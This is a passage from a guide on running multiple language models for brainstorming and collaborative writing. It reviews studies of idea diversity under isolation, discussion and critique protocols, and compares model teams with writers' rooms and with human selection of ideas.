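1. Give the actual brief to two or three current models and collect twenty ideas from each. Mix them up, hide their sources and rate them. General rankings are only a rough guide, since in the tests by Mathur and colleagues the models that did best on everyday questions were not always the best on scientific ones. Start with the model that has the most ideas worth developing, even if another has a higher average.
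2. Run the brief in ten fresh sessions of that model, with one idea each, and read the results together. If six are lamps, reword the brief and try again. If the lamps come back, plain separate sessions will waste most of the pool.
3. Write eight seeds and give each to its own session, with five ideas per seed. Use varied members of the target market or, where possible, problems that real students have described. Have each session draft short titles, revise them to differ from one another and then describe the products. Replace any seed whose ideas resemble those from another seed.
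4. Compare forty seeded ideas from the first model with a pool of twenty from it and twenty from the runner-up, using the same seeds for both. Keep the second model if it adds good ideas of a kind that the first one missed. If it adds only different wording or more weak ideas, give its places back to the first model.
5. If there is no time for any of this, divide the forty places among three or four strong models from different companies and give every session a different persona. No published result shows that this beats the best single model with the same personas, but it avoids depending on a model that happens to be fixated on desk organizers.

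## Choosing how the models interact: isolation, sharing, discussion and critique

After choosing the generators, the curator has to decide what each one reads from the others and when, because that text can change what it writes next.

### Five protocols

Suppose four agents are working on the dormitory brief. In the simplest protocol, they work separately, as a nominal group. Each agent receives the brief, plus its own persona or problem if the curator has written one, and returns ten ideas. A program then pools the ideas into one list.

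The nominal group technique adds a discussion. Delbecq, Van de Ven and Gustafson described it in a 1975 guide to planning meetings. With agents, it has four steps:

1. Each agent writes ideas without seeing the others'.
2. The program copies all the lists into a shared transcript.
3. The agents take turns commenting on the ideas and combining them.
4. Each agent ranks the ideas on its own, and the program adds up the rankings.

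In an open discussion, the agents share a transcript from the start. One agent proposes an idea, such as a desk lamp, the next reads it and responds, and they continue for a fixed number of turns. One agent then writes up the result. In *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a randomly chosen agent condensed each open discussion of 30 or 60 turns into a single idea of 80 to 100 words. A curator who wanted the other ideas would have to save the transcript.

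Splitting agents into subgroups limits which messages each agent reads. In the version that *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* tested, a program shuffles the agents into small groups before each round, and each agent's context includes only messages from groups it has belonged to. With four agents, two might discuss sleep while the other two discuss storage, and then they change partners. At the end, a leader agent reads the last few rounds and writes the final answer, so it may never see a first-round idea that nobody repeats.

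In rounds of proposal and critique, one agent proposes an idea, another points out its weaknesses, and the first revises it. One model can play both parts. Hu and colleagues tested a more competitive version called iterative refinement:

1. One agent proposes a new idea that is meant to be more creative than the existing ones.
2. All the agents rate it from 1 to 10, along with the current favorite and other recent ideas.
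3. The idea with the highest rating becomes the favorite.
4. The process ends when the same idea has come first several times in a row, or at the turn limit.

When the models work separately, the curator gets up to forty ideas, while the other protocols often end with one. Many experiments evaluate only that final idea, so they reveal little about the pool of ideas a curator would see.

### How much the results of separate sessions differ

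*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* covers more than 10,000 research proposals on 20 topics. Most teams consisted of copies of DeepSeek-V3, usually three. Each team discussed a topic and then wrote one proposal, and the researchers ran every setup 50 times per topic. The diversity scores therefore measure how much proposals from separate sessions differ, not how many ideas came up within a session.

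The researchers compared five kinds of team. The table gives each team's Vendi score (the effective number of distinct ideas) for all 20 topics together and for a typical single topic, and its quality score out of 10.

| Team | Vendi score, all topics | Vendi score, one topic | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year doctoral students, no leader | 8.08 | 2.76 | 7.88 |
| A senior leader and two collaborators | 6.93 | 2.29 | 8.03 |
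| Senior, mid-career and junior researchers | 6.08 | 2.53 | 8.32 |
| Senior researchers without distinct roles | 5.57 | 3.09 | 7.95 |
| Experts from different fields | 4.65 | 2.20 | 8.50 |

A curator has one brief, so the scores for one topic are more relevant than the scores for all topics, which the paper emphasizes. Senior researchers without distinct roles score highest on one topic, while the junior team leads by a wide margin across all topics. (One comparison in the paper implies that the senior researchers scored only 1.66, but this is probably a mix-up, because the paper reports the same score for a team of GPT-5.1 agents.) Another test, in groups without a leader, changed only the agents' seniority and the tone of their instructions. Senior personas scored 3.02 on average and junior ones 2.89, while tone made no reliable difference. Junior personas are therefore not a dependable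 way to get more variety.

The case against leaders and fixed expert roles is stronger. On a single topic, teams with either produced ideas that were 26 to 29 percent less varied than those from teams of senior researchers without distinct roles. The paper concludes that expertise reduces diversity only when combined with hierarchy. That fits the teams with a leader, but the teams of experts from different fields had no designated leader, so dividing the work by specialty may also reduce diversity.

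The transcripts show how a leader can narrow a discussion. Collaborators opened with phrases such as "Building on" in about 61 percent of the sessions with a leader, and with disagreement in fewer than 1 percent. In one neuroscience session, the leader assigned brain imaging to one collaborator and its limitations to the other, and the final title recombined the leader's opening topics. The interdisciplinary experts kept returning to multi-scale models, synaptic plasticity and clinical use in their proposals. The junior teams' neuroscience proposals ranged from memory replay in the hippocampus to alternatives to backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks.

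The quality scores deserve less trust because DeepSeek-V3 judged proposals it had also written. It rated the interdisciplinary proposals as more novel than the junior teams' (8.02 against 6.48) but less workable (6.42 against 7.95). The team with the least varied proposals therefore had the most novel individual ones, at least according to this judge.

### Blind writing and subgroups

Writing alone before a discussion should protect the agents' independence, and the paper recommends it for that reason. In the first round, blind writing did produce the most varied contributions. But the final proposals were no more varied than after a discussion in which all three agents could read everything from the start, and with two of the three teams they were clearly less so:

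| Vendi score for one topic | All agents read everything | Blind writing first |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, senior researchers | 3.13 | 2.67 |
| DeepSeek-V3, doctoral students | 2.24 | 2.20 |
| GPT-5.1, experts from different fields | 2.82 | 2.53 |

With GPT-5.1, blind writing did beat the study's standard discussion, which scored 1.66. So the details of a discussion can matter more than whether it starts with blind writing.

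One possible explanation is that each session had to merge several drafts into a single proposal. If all the drafts came from the same model, the merged version may have kept what they had in common and dropped the unusual parts. The study didn't test this. Whatever the cause, a curator can avoid the problem by saving the lists from the blind round before the discussion reduces them to one idea.

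With subgroups, by contrast, the variety of what agents wrote rose again midway through the session, and agents criticized one another more often in later turns than under the other protocols. The evidence about final proposals is more limited. Subgroups reduced diversity with o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, but that comparison also mixed different personas.

Brainwriting may be a better way for agents to share. *Beyond Final Outcomes* (2026) counted the distinct claims agents produced under several protocols. The final count averaged 19.5 for free discussion, 20.0 for the nominal group technique and 24.0 for brainwriting. A claim is smaller than an idea, though, so agents could produce more claims by describing one idea in more detail.

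### How good the final idea is

Hu and colleagues collected 4,541 ideas from teams of three or six agents, 341 from human teams of the same sizes and 179 from single agents. The six tasks included reducing plastic waste, keeping employees from quitting and coping with a pandemic that spreads when people say "sorry". GPT-4.1 rewrote every idea in the same plain style. Five trained human judges then rated novelty and usefulness without knowing where the ideas came from. The researchers rescaled both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and multiplied them to get a creativity score.

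Model teams averaged 0.297 and human teams 0.151. Nearly all of the difference came from novelty, since the two groups' usefulness ratings were almost equal (0.583 and 0.569). The human teams had at most 12 minutes per task and had to take turns speaking, so they worked under conditions that cause production blocking.

The comparison between protocols is more useful to a curator. Besides open discussion and iterative refinement, Hu and colleagues tested two other protocols. In instructed discussion, each agent in turn accepts the current idea, substantially revises it or replaces it. In progressive improvement, each agent writes five radically novel ideas, and the team then makes the most novel ones more useful. Teams without discussion generated ideas, rated them and submitted the highest-rated one.

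| Creativity score | GPT-4.1 | o3, low effort | o3, high effort | Mixed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.253 | 0.289 | 0.306 | – |
| Team, no discussion | 0.212 | 0.331 | 0.322 | 0.313 |
| Open discussion | 0.224 | 0.307 | 0.329 | 0.283 |
| Instructed discussion | 0.277 | 0.341 | 0.345 | 0.295 |
| Progressive improvement | 0.296 | 0.332 | 0.324 | 0.308 |
| Iterative refinement | 0.308 | 0.345 | 0.343 | 0.309 |

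The team scores are for three agents with different personas. Iterative refinement raised GPT-4.1's score by 45 percent over a team without discussion. The team without discussion did worse than a single agent, so the gain over a single agent was smaller, at 22 percent. Compared with no discussion, refinement also raised novelty from 0.313 to 0.613 but lowered usefulness from 0.674 to 0.528. A manufacturer that needs a practical idea might therefore prefer one produced without discussion.

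The choice of protocol made little difference to the scores of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that works through a problem before it answers. At high effort, its scores under the best and worst protocols differed by only 0.023, compared with 0.096 for GPT-4.1. Hu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models already do some of this deliberation internally. Teams that mixed DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 scored slightly higher without discussion than with any form of it. Many of today's leading models also reason before answering, so o3 is probably a better guide to them than GPT-4.1, although both date from April 2025.

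### Is a team better than a single agent?

Hu and colleagues also compared each single agent with the best protocol for the same model. The team won every time, by 0.298 to 0.253 for GPT-4.1, 0.345 to 0.289 for o3 at low effort and 0.345 to 0.306 at high effort. (The first figure is below the 0.308 in the table, probably because it also covers larger teams and teams without varied personas.)

Picking the best protocol after seeing the results flatters the teams. The winner of five usually owes part of its lead to luck, and a curator with a new brief doesn't know in advance which protocol will win. Averaging the five protocols in the table gives a more sober comparison:

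| Model | Single agent | Average of five protocols | Team's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.253 | 0.263 | 0.010 |
| o3, low effort | 0.289 | 0.331 | 0.042 |
| o3, high effort | 0.306 | 0.333 | 0.027 |

The advantage almost disappears for GPT-4.1 but is still about 9 percent for o3 at high effort, which is worth having if the extra calls are cheap.

A team also makes many more attempts. Over 30 turns of iterative refinement, three agents would write 30 proposals and rate each one three times, which would take up to 120 model calls if every rating needs its own call. A fairer comparison would be with one agent that writes 30 ideas for the same three judges to rate. Hu and colleagues checked that the amount of text didn't explain the differences between protocols, but this check only compared teams with other teams. Much of the benefit may still come from generating and rating many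 ideas, and the agents may not need to discuss anything.

Teams had more creative ideas when their discussions covered a wide range of subjects. One discussion of plastic waste moved from economic incentives to blockchain, biotechnology and finally living organisms, and the resulting idea scored 0.551. Another kept refining a competition to reduce plastic use, and its idea scored 0.090. This is a correlation, so forcing agents to change the subject might not make their ideas more creative.

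### Critics and rounds

In *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation*, Ueda, Hirota and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini generate 7,000 research ideas, 100 for each combination of seven topics and ten setups. They then removed any idea too similar to another.

| Setup | Distinct ideas per 100 |
|---|---|
| No critique | 69 |
| One round of self-critique | 77 |
| Two rounds | 80 |
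| Three rounds | 85 |
| Four rounds | 86 |
| Three parallel critics, one round | 80 |
| Four parallel critics, one round | 79 |
| One round, specialist critic | 76 |
| One round, specialist proposer | 81 |

Ueda and colleagues conclude that more agents, more rounds and more varied personas each raise diversity. Their results support this most clearly for rounds, with most of the gain coming by the third. The extra agents were parallel critics, all run on the same model, and going from one critic to three added only three distinct ideas. Giving a specialist persona to the agent that proposed and revised ideas helped, but giving one to the critic did not.

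Some of this gain may be superficial. Critique tends to make an idea more detailed, and two detailed versions of the same idea could differ enough in wording to pass a similarity filter as separate ideas.

The study compared quality by having GPT-4 choose between proposals from each alternative setup and proposals from a single round of self-critique. The alternative setup's share of the ten highest-ranked proposals ranged from 41 to 55 percent, where 50 percent would be a tie. The specialist critic did best. No people rated the proposals, so the study is better evidence that critique reduces near-duplicates than that it improves ideas.

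Longer conversations seem to add little. Hu and colleagues found no reliable difference between 30 and 60 turns. For *The Virtual Roundtable*, Dorn, Khan and Mumford (2026) ran 34 sessions in which 13 personas discussed AI smart glasses for between 0 and 25 minutes before submitting ideas. After longer discussions, the ideas drew on far more of what others had said, but were not reliably more or less diverse. The longest chain of influences behind an idea grew from an average of 11 steps to 71.

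Discussion may still reduce variety despite that result. Even in the sessions without a discussion phase, agents could read a shared board while submitting ideas, and the software turned near-duplicates into votes for the existing idea. This filter would hide some of the repetition that a long discussion might cause. Dorn and colleagues argue that discussion also leads to better choices among ideas, but their experiment measured only influence and diversity.

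### Team size and personas

Adding agents to a discussion brings small gains in variety at best. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, going from three agents to seven raised the Vendi score for a typical topic from 3.09 to 3.32, or 7 percent, and six agents scored slightly higher than seven. The paper also reports the score divided by the number of agents, which fell from 1.03 to 0.47. This ratio is less informative than the 7 percent increase because each session still produced one proposal, so the ratio would have fallen even if every added agent had helped somewhat.

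Bigger teams' ideas were not more creative either. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, GPT-4.1 teams scored 0.280 for creativity with three agents and 0.271 with six, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The larger teams' ideas were more novel but less useful. Creativity fell by a similarly small amount in larger human teams.

VirSci, a simulated community of scientists, worked best with eight agents, according to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of automated research. With five rounds of discussion, its novelty score was 5.24, compared with 4.94 for a different, single-agent system. The 5.24 is the best score from several configurations, and the two systems differ in more than the number of agents.

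Personas made ideas less novel but more useful, and left overall creativity almost unchanged. Hu and colleagues gave some GPT-4.1 teams personas based on real participants in the human teams. Teams with a different persona for each agent scored 0.267 for creativity, and teams without personas scored 0.269. The personas lowered novelty from 0.541 to 0.480 and raised usefulness from 0.534 to 0.585, so the two effects canceled out in the creativity score. These scores don't measure how varied a pool of ideas is, so they don't contradict the evidence that personas increase variety.

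### Why the studies seem to disagree

The three main studies measured different things:

| Study | Main outcome | Judge of quality | Main models |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* | How much the results of separate sessions differ | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
| Hu and colleagues | Creativity of one final idea | Five people | GPT-4.1 and o3 |
| Ueda and colleagues | Share of ideas left after removing near-duplicates | GPT-4 | GPT-4o mini |

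A protocol can improve the final idea while making sessions more alike. Suppose four teams each start with a different idea for the dormitory brief and refine it until all four arrive at a lamp that dims when the roommate falls asleep. Every session improved by Hu and colleagues' measure, but the Vendi score fell from four ideas to one. That loss matters to someone who wants a portfolio of ideas, but much less to someone who runs a single session and wants one product.

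The results on rounds are also compatible, because the studies started from different points. Ueda and colleagues compared no critique with up to four rounds and found that most of the benefit came in the early rounds. Hu and colleagues started at 30 turns, when adding more had probably stopped producing any such benefit.

Who judged the ideas matters most for the studies' claims about quality. Only Hu and colleagues used human judges, so their finding that iterative refinement helped GPT-4.1 is stronger than the other two studies' claims about better ideas. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* has the better evidence on variety because it checked its measure against human judgments. None of the three studies combined human ratings of quality with a measure of the pool's variety, which is the combination a curator would most like to see.

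### Isolation preserves differences but cannot create them

An agent's ideas depend on its model and its context. Let *z* be the context one agent starts with, *z′* the context of another, and *h* the transcript they share. If both use the same model, they draw their ideas from these distributions:

| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Working separately | p(x given z) | p(x given z′) |
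| Sharing a transcript | p(x given z and h) | p(x given z′ and h) |

When agents work separately, they don't see a shared transcript *h*, so each agent's ideas continue to reflect its own starting context. Sharing the transcript makes a growing part of both contexts identical, which can make the ideas more alike. But working separately can't preserve differences if the starting contexts *z* and *z′* are the same brief, which is why 100 separate one-idea sessions of GPT-4o produced such a repetitive pool of ideas.

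One experiment fits this account. In *Persona-based Multi-Agent Collaboration for Brainstorming*, Straub, Khan and colleagues (2025) asked pairs of GPT-4.1 agents how technology could improve the training of medical staff. Each agent contributed 15 ideas, working separately, together, or separately for the first five and together for the last ten. Software grouped the ideas by meaning, and the researchers scored how well the groups matched the agents. A score of 1 means each group contains only one agent's ideas, and 0.5 means the two agents' ideas are completely mixed.

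| Pair | Separate | Together | Separate, then together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two generalists | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Doctor and nurse | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Doctor and virtual-reality engineer | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Dentist and iPhone software engineer | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

Keeping the generalists apart did not make them more distinct. The dentist and the software engineer were the most distinct when separate and became less so once they could read each other's ideas. These differences are small, since a gap of 0.10 is about three ideas out of 30. Distinct agents don't guarantee a varied pool. When the pairs worked separately, each generalist's ideas spanned a wider range of themes than the doctor's or the virtual-reality engineer's.

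Combining different models can also make a group's ideas more varied. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, junior teams that combined DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 3.40 for variety on a typical topic, compared with 2.76 for teams of DeepSeek-V3 alone. The mixed teams were more varied on 19 of the 20 topics, even though their members read one another's messages. A smaller test on five topics found no gain for the same kind of team, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

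One clear advantage of sharing is that agents can avoid repeating ideas they have seen. In teams without discussion, Hu and colleagues compared agents that wrote independently with agents that read the earlier ideas and had to propose something different. The independent teams' final ideas scored 0.033 lower, mainly because they were less novel. The independent agents had different personas, so varying their contexts didn't remove the benefit of seeing earlier ideas. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of reading other ideas from the effect of being told to differ.

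For the dormitory brief, this evidence favors separate work first and limited sharing afterwards. Each agent would start from its own student or problem and write seven ideas alone, and the curator would save the lists. Each agent would then read the merged list and add three products that meet needs nobody has covered. The total is still forty ideas, twelve of them written after reading the others. Critique can wait until the curator has a shortlist, and two or three rounds on each idea are probably enough. The curator should keep both the original and the revised version, because refinement can make an idea more novel but less useful.

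## What writers' rooms add: assigned roles and one person who decides

Brainstorming ends with a list of ideas. Writers on a television series have to finish scripts, so they also plan, draft, criticize and rewrite, and at each stage someone has to decide which ideas to keep.

Suppose a comedy set in a dormitory needs an episode about two roommates, one of whom works nights. The writers pitch stories to the room. Once the showrunner likes one, they "break" it, working out what happens in each part of the episode before anyone writes dialogue. Final Draft's *Who's in a TV Writers' Room?* lists typical questions, such as what the secondary story is and what emotional turn comes in the second act. One writer then drafts the script. According to MasterClass' *Writers Room Explained*, the room usually reviews the draft and gives notes (criticism and suggested changes), and the writer may rewrite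 it several times before it goes to the studio and network for approval.

The showrunner has the final say over the scripts, and also supervises every part of production and approves the heads of department (Higueras-Ruiz, Gómez-Pérez and Alberich-Pascual, 2021, *The showrunner's skills and responsibilities in the creation and production process*). Hope for Film's *Inside the Writers Room Post 2* (2014) says someone has to be a filter, because otherwise the writers "will just go on talking", but it also describes a showrunner who prefers to work one on one with the writer of each episode. There is no standard writers' room, and a writer interviewed in *New in the Room* (2023) doubts that anything can prepare a newcomer for one.

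### How a room differs from a brainstorming session

Osborn wanted groups to save criticism for later, but writers in a room criticize one another's work all the time. They also work together for months or years, while the students in most brainstorming experiments met once. A television writer can learn what the showrunner tends to reject and build on a joke from an earlier season. *The Writing of Television Drama* attributes the success of series from DR, the Danish public broadcaster, partly to long-running collaborations and DR's trust in its writers.

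The ideas a writers' room chooses must also fit together, unlike the dormitory products, where the blackout curtain doesn't have to go with the desk lamp. If a roommate in the comedy quits her night job in episode three, she can't miss a party because of a shift in episode five. This is one reason to give a single person the final decision. The producer of DR's political drama *Borgen*, quoted in The Copenhagen Post's *Borgen supremacy* (2012), described the formula as having "one vision", the writer's, and sticking to it.

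A room therefore needs variety while the writers are pitching and agreement once the showrunner has chosen. Likewise, a shared transcript that makes models' ideas more alike hurts brainstorming but helps when several agents write scenes for one story.

### Who gets heard

Most research on writers' rooms relies on interviews and observation. For *Writing Hollywood*, Phalen conducted interviews and spent six weeks as a participant observer at a prime-time drama. Felicia D. Henderson's ethnography, quoted in *In the Room Where She Happens* (Los Angeles Review of Books), describes a room divided into "the Included" and "the Excluded", who are outside the clique that the room's culture favors.

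Some writers keep ideas to themselves. In 2026, Written By, the magazine of the Writers Guild of America West, reported that Celeste Hughey, now a showrunner, had been too intimidated to pitch anything when she was the most junior writer on the series *Dead to Me*. Her silence resembles evaluation apprehension. Welch, in *The Writers of A Star Is Born (1937)*, recalls delaying a pitch to protect her idea from other people's changes. She expected the room to give her story a marriage she didn't want, so she waited until she had a version in which the wife had already remarried.

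Surveys suggest that a pitch's reception depends partly on who makes it. Think Tank for Inclusion & Equity's *Behind the Scenes* (2022) asked 876 television writers whether a room had ever rejected their idea and then accepted it from someone else. This had happened to 61 percent of women of color, 45 percent of white women, 42 percent of men of color and 37 percent of white men. In the 2021 edition, writers from underrepresented groups reported being talked over almost twice as often as other writers did. About 12 percent of underrepresented writers had been reprimanded, fired or not asked back for speaking out against problematic content, compared with 5 percent of others.

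These percentages don't describe all television writers, because the 2022 survey went out through the organization's own channels and 89 percent of respondents belonged to a historically excluded group. A room may also accept an idea the second time because the story has changed or the second pitch was better. Still, so many writers reported the experience that a first rejection seems a poor reason to delete an idea.

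Having a single decider can also be a weakness, because a room loses ideas when its members are afraid of that person. In the 2022 survey, 76 percent of the showrunners had received no management training before or during the job, and 67 percent of the writers who had experienced harassment said their showrunner was responsible.

This research can't show that rooms write better television than lone writers, because nobody gave the same series to both and compared the scripts. *The Workings of a Writers' Room* (2013) notes that European broadcasters have rarely used rooms for high-profile drama. DR did move from single writers to teams, and its series became international hits, but a study that selects successful shows can't show how often the same method fails. Writers' rooms are therefore a source of designs to test.

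### Agents' Room: nine agents with assigned parts

In *Agents' Room* (2024), Huot, Amplayo and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe their story-writing system as very loosely modeled on a writers' room. Four agents plan the story, each handling either the central conflict, the characters, the setting or the plot. Five other agents then each write one part of it, from the exposition to the resolution.

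The agents communicate through a scratchpad, a shared text that begins with the user's request. Each agent reads the whole scratchpad and adds its contribution under its name, so the agent that writes the climax can use the characters' goals and the earlier events. The planning agents write only on the scratchpad, while the writing agents also add their sections to the finished story. A program called the orchestrator selects the next agent. In the experiments it followed a fixed order, and no agent criticized or rewrote another's work. The system copies a writers' room's division of labor but has no equivalent of the room's feedback or of a showrunner who rejects a weak plot.

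The researchers compared stories from versions of the system with stories that the same model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote in one go, and with stories by human writers. Annotators who were writers or had studied a related subject gave 9,900 ratings. These appear to cover 1,980 pairs of stories, each rated overall and for plot, creativity, development and language. The annotators preferred the human stories. Among the machine-written stories, they preferred those from versions with separate writing agents, especially after the researchers fine-tuned each agent for its task.

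Before fine-tuning, the stories also differed greatly in length and in how often they repeated three-word phrases from one another:

| Source | Average words | Repetition across stories |
|---|---|---|
| Model, in one go | 1,207 | 33.4 |
| Planning agents and one simple writing agent | 926 | 33.5 |
| Writing agents only | 3,278 | 44.1 |
| Planning and writing agents | 3,034 | 43.3 |
| Human writers | 1,439 | 19.2 |

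The versions that people liked best wrote stories more than twice as long as the single model's. Huot and colleagues checked for a preference for longer stories and found that raters chose the longer one only about 51 percent of the time. But that figure includes the human stories, which usually beat much longer machine-written ones, so it could hide a preference for length among the machine-written stories. The long stories also shared more phrases with one another, though longer texts probably do that anyway.

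The results are weak evidence that separate planning helps. Planning agents paired with one simple writer did poorly, and the two best versions both used the fine-tuned writing agents, one with planners and one without. Most of the improvement seems to come from writing the story in sections.

*OpenMic* (2026), a system for Chinese stand-up comedy, is closer to a real writers' room because it includes feedback on drafts. One agent plans the routine, another writes it, and a quality controller either approves the script or returns it with specific changes to make.

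### Blind peer review

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Review*, designed a procedure to give agents criticism without making their stories converge. It uses three agents with different personas, such as a humanistic writer and an ecological writer:

1. Each agent writes a science fiction story of about 300 words on its own.
2. Each agent reads the others' first drafts and comments on them, for example on their originality or the logic of their imagined technology.
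3. Each agent revises its own story using the comments it received. It never sees how the others revised theirs.

The procedure runs for three rounds. Li and colleagues compared it with four other conditions on 100 writing prompts, using Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model. GPT-4o scored each story from 0 to 5 on five qualities, including character depth and world-building. The table shows each condition's average across the five scores and how far its stories were in meaning, on average, from the closest passages in about 1,000 classic science fiction works.

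| Condition | What an agent works from | Score | Distance from classics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | The prompt only; it writes once | 3.54 | 0.345 |
| Teacher | Advice and feedback from a teacher agent | 3.64 | 0.393 |
| Debate | Other agents' drafts and challenges to its own | 3.74 | 0.424 |
| Discussion | Other agents' drafts as they change | 3.84 | 0.435 |
| Blind peer review | Others' first drafts and comments on its own | 4.00 | 0.441 |

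Blind review came first on both measures. Li and colleagues think this is because limiting what agents see preserves each agent's "independent creative trajectories". But both measures assess one story at a time, so they don't show how much the three agents' stories differed from one another. The discussion group's stories were also almost as far from the classics, even though its members saw every revision. Blind review differs from discussion in both adding targeted comments and hiding the revisions, so a fair test of blindness would give two groups the same comments and let only one see the revised drafts.

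The higher scores may also come from extra work. Blind review takes about nine times as much work as a single story, so a better comparison would let the single agent write nine stories and submit the best. Nine students rated the blind-review stories and broadly agreed with GPT-4o, which supports using it to judge those stories. The students did not rate stories from the other conditions, so their ratings don't confirm the ranking of the five procedures.

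Three agents gave the best results, and scores on all five qualities fell with more. Scores on most qualities also peaked at three rounds.

### Comedy agents with a shared record of criticism

In *Multi-Agent Comedy Club* (2026), Hong, Li and colleagues tested something closer to a writers' room's shared history. Their simulated comedy club had 35 agents, all running on GPT-4o mini: a host, five performers, three critics and 26 audience members. The host announced a topic, and each performer wrote one monologue of about 1,200 words. The critics and audience then discussed the monologues, and a program saved the most useful comments in a database. Before the next topic, the program retrieved relevant comments and added them to each performer's context. Performers never revised a monologue, so criticism could affect only their later work.

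The researchers ran the same 50 topics with and without the discussion, which gave 250 pairs of monologues. Five people judged each pair without knowing which was which. A majority preferred the monologue from the club with discussion in 75.6 percent of pairs, and average ratings for amusement rose from 2.33 to 2.85 out of 5. The judges often disagreed, and a single vote decided 47 percent of the pairs.

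Criticism also changed the style of the comedy. Ratings for aggressive humor rose by 0.42 points, nearly as much as those for amusement, while ratings for friendly humor rose by only 0.08. Hong and colleagues suggest that edgier material may attract more distinctive reactions, which then influence later monologues. Discussion also tended to produce the same techniques whatever the topic, such as committing to a premise early, escalating in one direction and ending decisively. These may be good habits for a comedian, but five performers who all adopt them could become harder to tell apart. The experiment didn't measure how similar the monologues were.

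It is also unclear whether the performers needed an audience. Those without discussion received no feedback, so a fixed page of advice on writing comedy might have helped them as much as the comments helped the others.

### What writers asked for

*NarrativeLoom* (Ma, Zha and colleagues, 2026) began with interviews of five writers who had between two and more than fifteen years of experience and had all used AI writing tools. The writers wanted to work in small units, such as story beats (single steps in a plot), so that they could change direction without losing the structure. They also wanted several perspectives, because a single chatbot tended to continue what they were already doing, and help keeping characters and events consistent when several voices contributed. Finally, they wanted to keep control, and one said a story was hers because "I am the one making the final decisions".

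The researchers based their tool on blind variation and selective retention, a theory of creativity that the psychologist Donald Campbell published in 1960. In this theory, people first produce many variations without knowing which will succeed, then keep the promising ones. NarrativeLoom assigns these two stages to different participants:

1. Ten GPT-4o personas, such as a mystery writer and a romance writer, each propose the next beat without seeing the others' proposals.
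2. Software checks the proposals against the story so far. It labels contradictions and ranks consistent beats higher, but deletes nothing.
3. The user picks a beat and can edit it.
4. The model expands the beat into 800 to 1,000 words, which become part of the context for the next ten proposals.

The personas work as a nominal group within each beat, but they all continue from the story the user has chosen. This resolves much of the conflict between variety and coherence.

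Fifty people each wrote one story with NarrativeLoom and one with an ordinary chatbot running on the same model. They rated NarrativeLoom higher for the diversity of its suggestions (4.08 against 3.66 out of 5). It also scored higher for novelty and lower for coherence, but neither difference was statistically significant. Four professional writers and producers then compared 20 pairs of stories, with two judges per pair, and chose the NarrativeLoom story in 38 of 40 decisions.

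But the NarrativeLoom stories were also about twice as long, averaging 3,803 words against 1,908. The tool expands every beat automatically, while chatbot users had to ask for more text. The study also excluded anyone who completed fewer than two beats in NarrativeLoom, which may have removed people who found it hard to use. The tool combines personas, beats and a choice of ten options, so the experiment can't show which of them helped, and ten proposals from plain GPT-4o might have done nearly as well.

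### Running a room of models

For the dormitory comedy, a curator could ask four models for three plots each, at about 80 words per plot, without letting them see one another's answers. The curator could read all twelve plots in a few minutes, whereas twelve finished scripts of 3,000 words each would total 36,000 words. This saving is the best reason to separate planning from drafting, since Agents' Room doesn't show that plans improve the final story. Once the curator has chosen a plot, a model can outline it, and the curator can correct the outline before asking for a draft. Everyone who works on the draft should see the approved outline, because at this stage the parts need to agree.

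Critics should see the draft they are reviewing and reveal as little as possible about competing versions. A critic could point out that the night-shift roommate has no reason to come home in the second act, but leave the writer to find one. If a critic gives every writer the same solution, the drafts are likely to converge. The curator can go further than Li and colleagues by using fresh sessions as critics, so that no writer reads another's draft. The curator should also keep verdicts out of the generators' contexts while they are still pitching, because models that see which plots won may offer more of the same.

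One person, the curator, should make the final choice and take responsibility for it. Models can flag contradictions, as they do in NarrativeLoom, but the curator should decide whether a contradiction is a mistake or the start of a better plot. A program can remove the models' names and shuffle their pitches before the curator reads them, which gives the curator an advantage over a showrunner, who knows who is pitching. The program can also save each rejected pitch with the reason for rejecting it, so the curator can reconsider it if the story changes.

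## Selecting ideas: the human curator and model judges

Nominal groups produce more good ideas than interactive groups. Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe (2006), in *Productivity is not enough*, tested whether nominal groups also choose better ones. University of Amsterdam students in groups of three suggested ways to improve teaching in the psychology department, then picked their four best ideas. Interactive groups did both tasks together, while members of nominal groups worked alone and chose from their own lists.

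A trained rater scored every idea from 1 to 5 for originality and for feasibility, and an idea counted as good if it was above average on both. To compare choices, the researchers took the three top-ranked ideas from each interactive group and the favorite of each of the three members of a nominal group. Rietzschel gives the figures for 42 groups in his thesis:

| Average per group | Nominal | Interactive |
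|---|---|---|
| Different ideas | 57.1 | 27.5 |
| Good ideas | 13.1 | 4.2 |
| Originality of all ideas | 1.56 | 1.40 |
| Originality of the chosen ideas | 1.50 | 1.55 |
| Feasibility of all ideas | 3.69 | 3.94 |
| Feasibility of the chosen ideas | 3.85 | 3.77 |

The nominal groups had three times as many good ideas to choose from as the interactive groups, but their choices were no better. Across all groups, the number of good ideas correlated at 0.02 with the originality of the chosen ideas and at 0.09 with their feasibility. Both kinds of group did about as well as if they had picked at random from their own lists. The interactive groups were still more satisfied with their choices (7.4 out of 9, compared with 6.6 for the nominal groups).

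Members of the nominal groups never saw one another's lists, whereas a curator reads the whole pool. In two other experiments that Rietzschel reviews, the members of nominal groups chose together from their pooled lists. These groups chose more original ideas than the interactive groups in Putman and Paulus (2003), but not in Faure (2004). A larger supply of good ideas may therefore help sometimes, but not reliably.

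The finding that selections were no better than a random draw also depends on the rater's standard. In video recordings, many groups discussed specific complaints about their courses. A student who picks the change he most wants is not choosing at random, even if a rater finds the idea ordinary.

### What people look for when they choose
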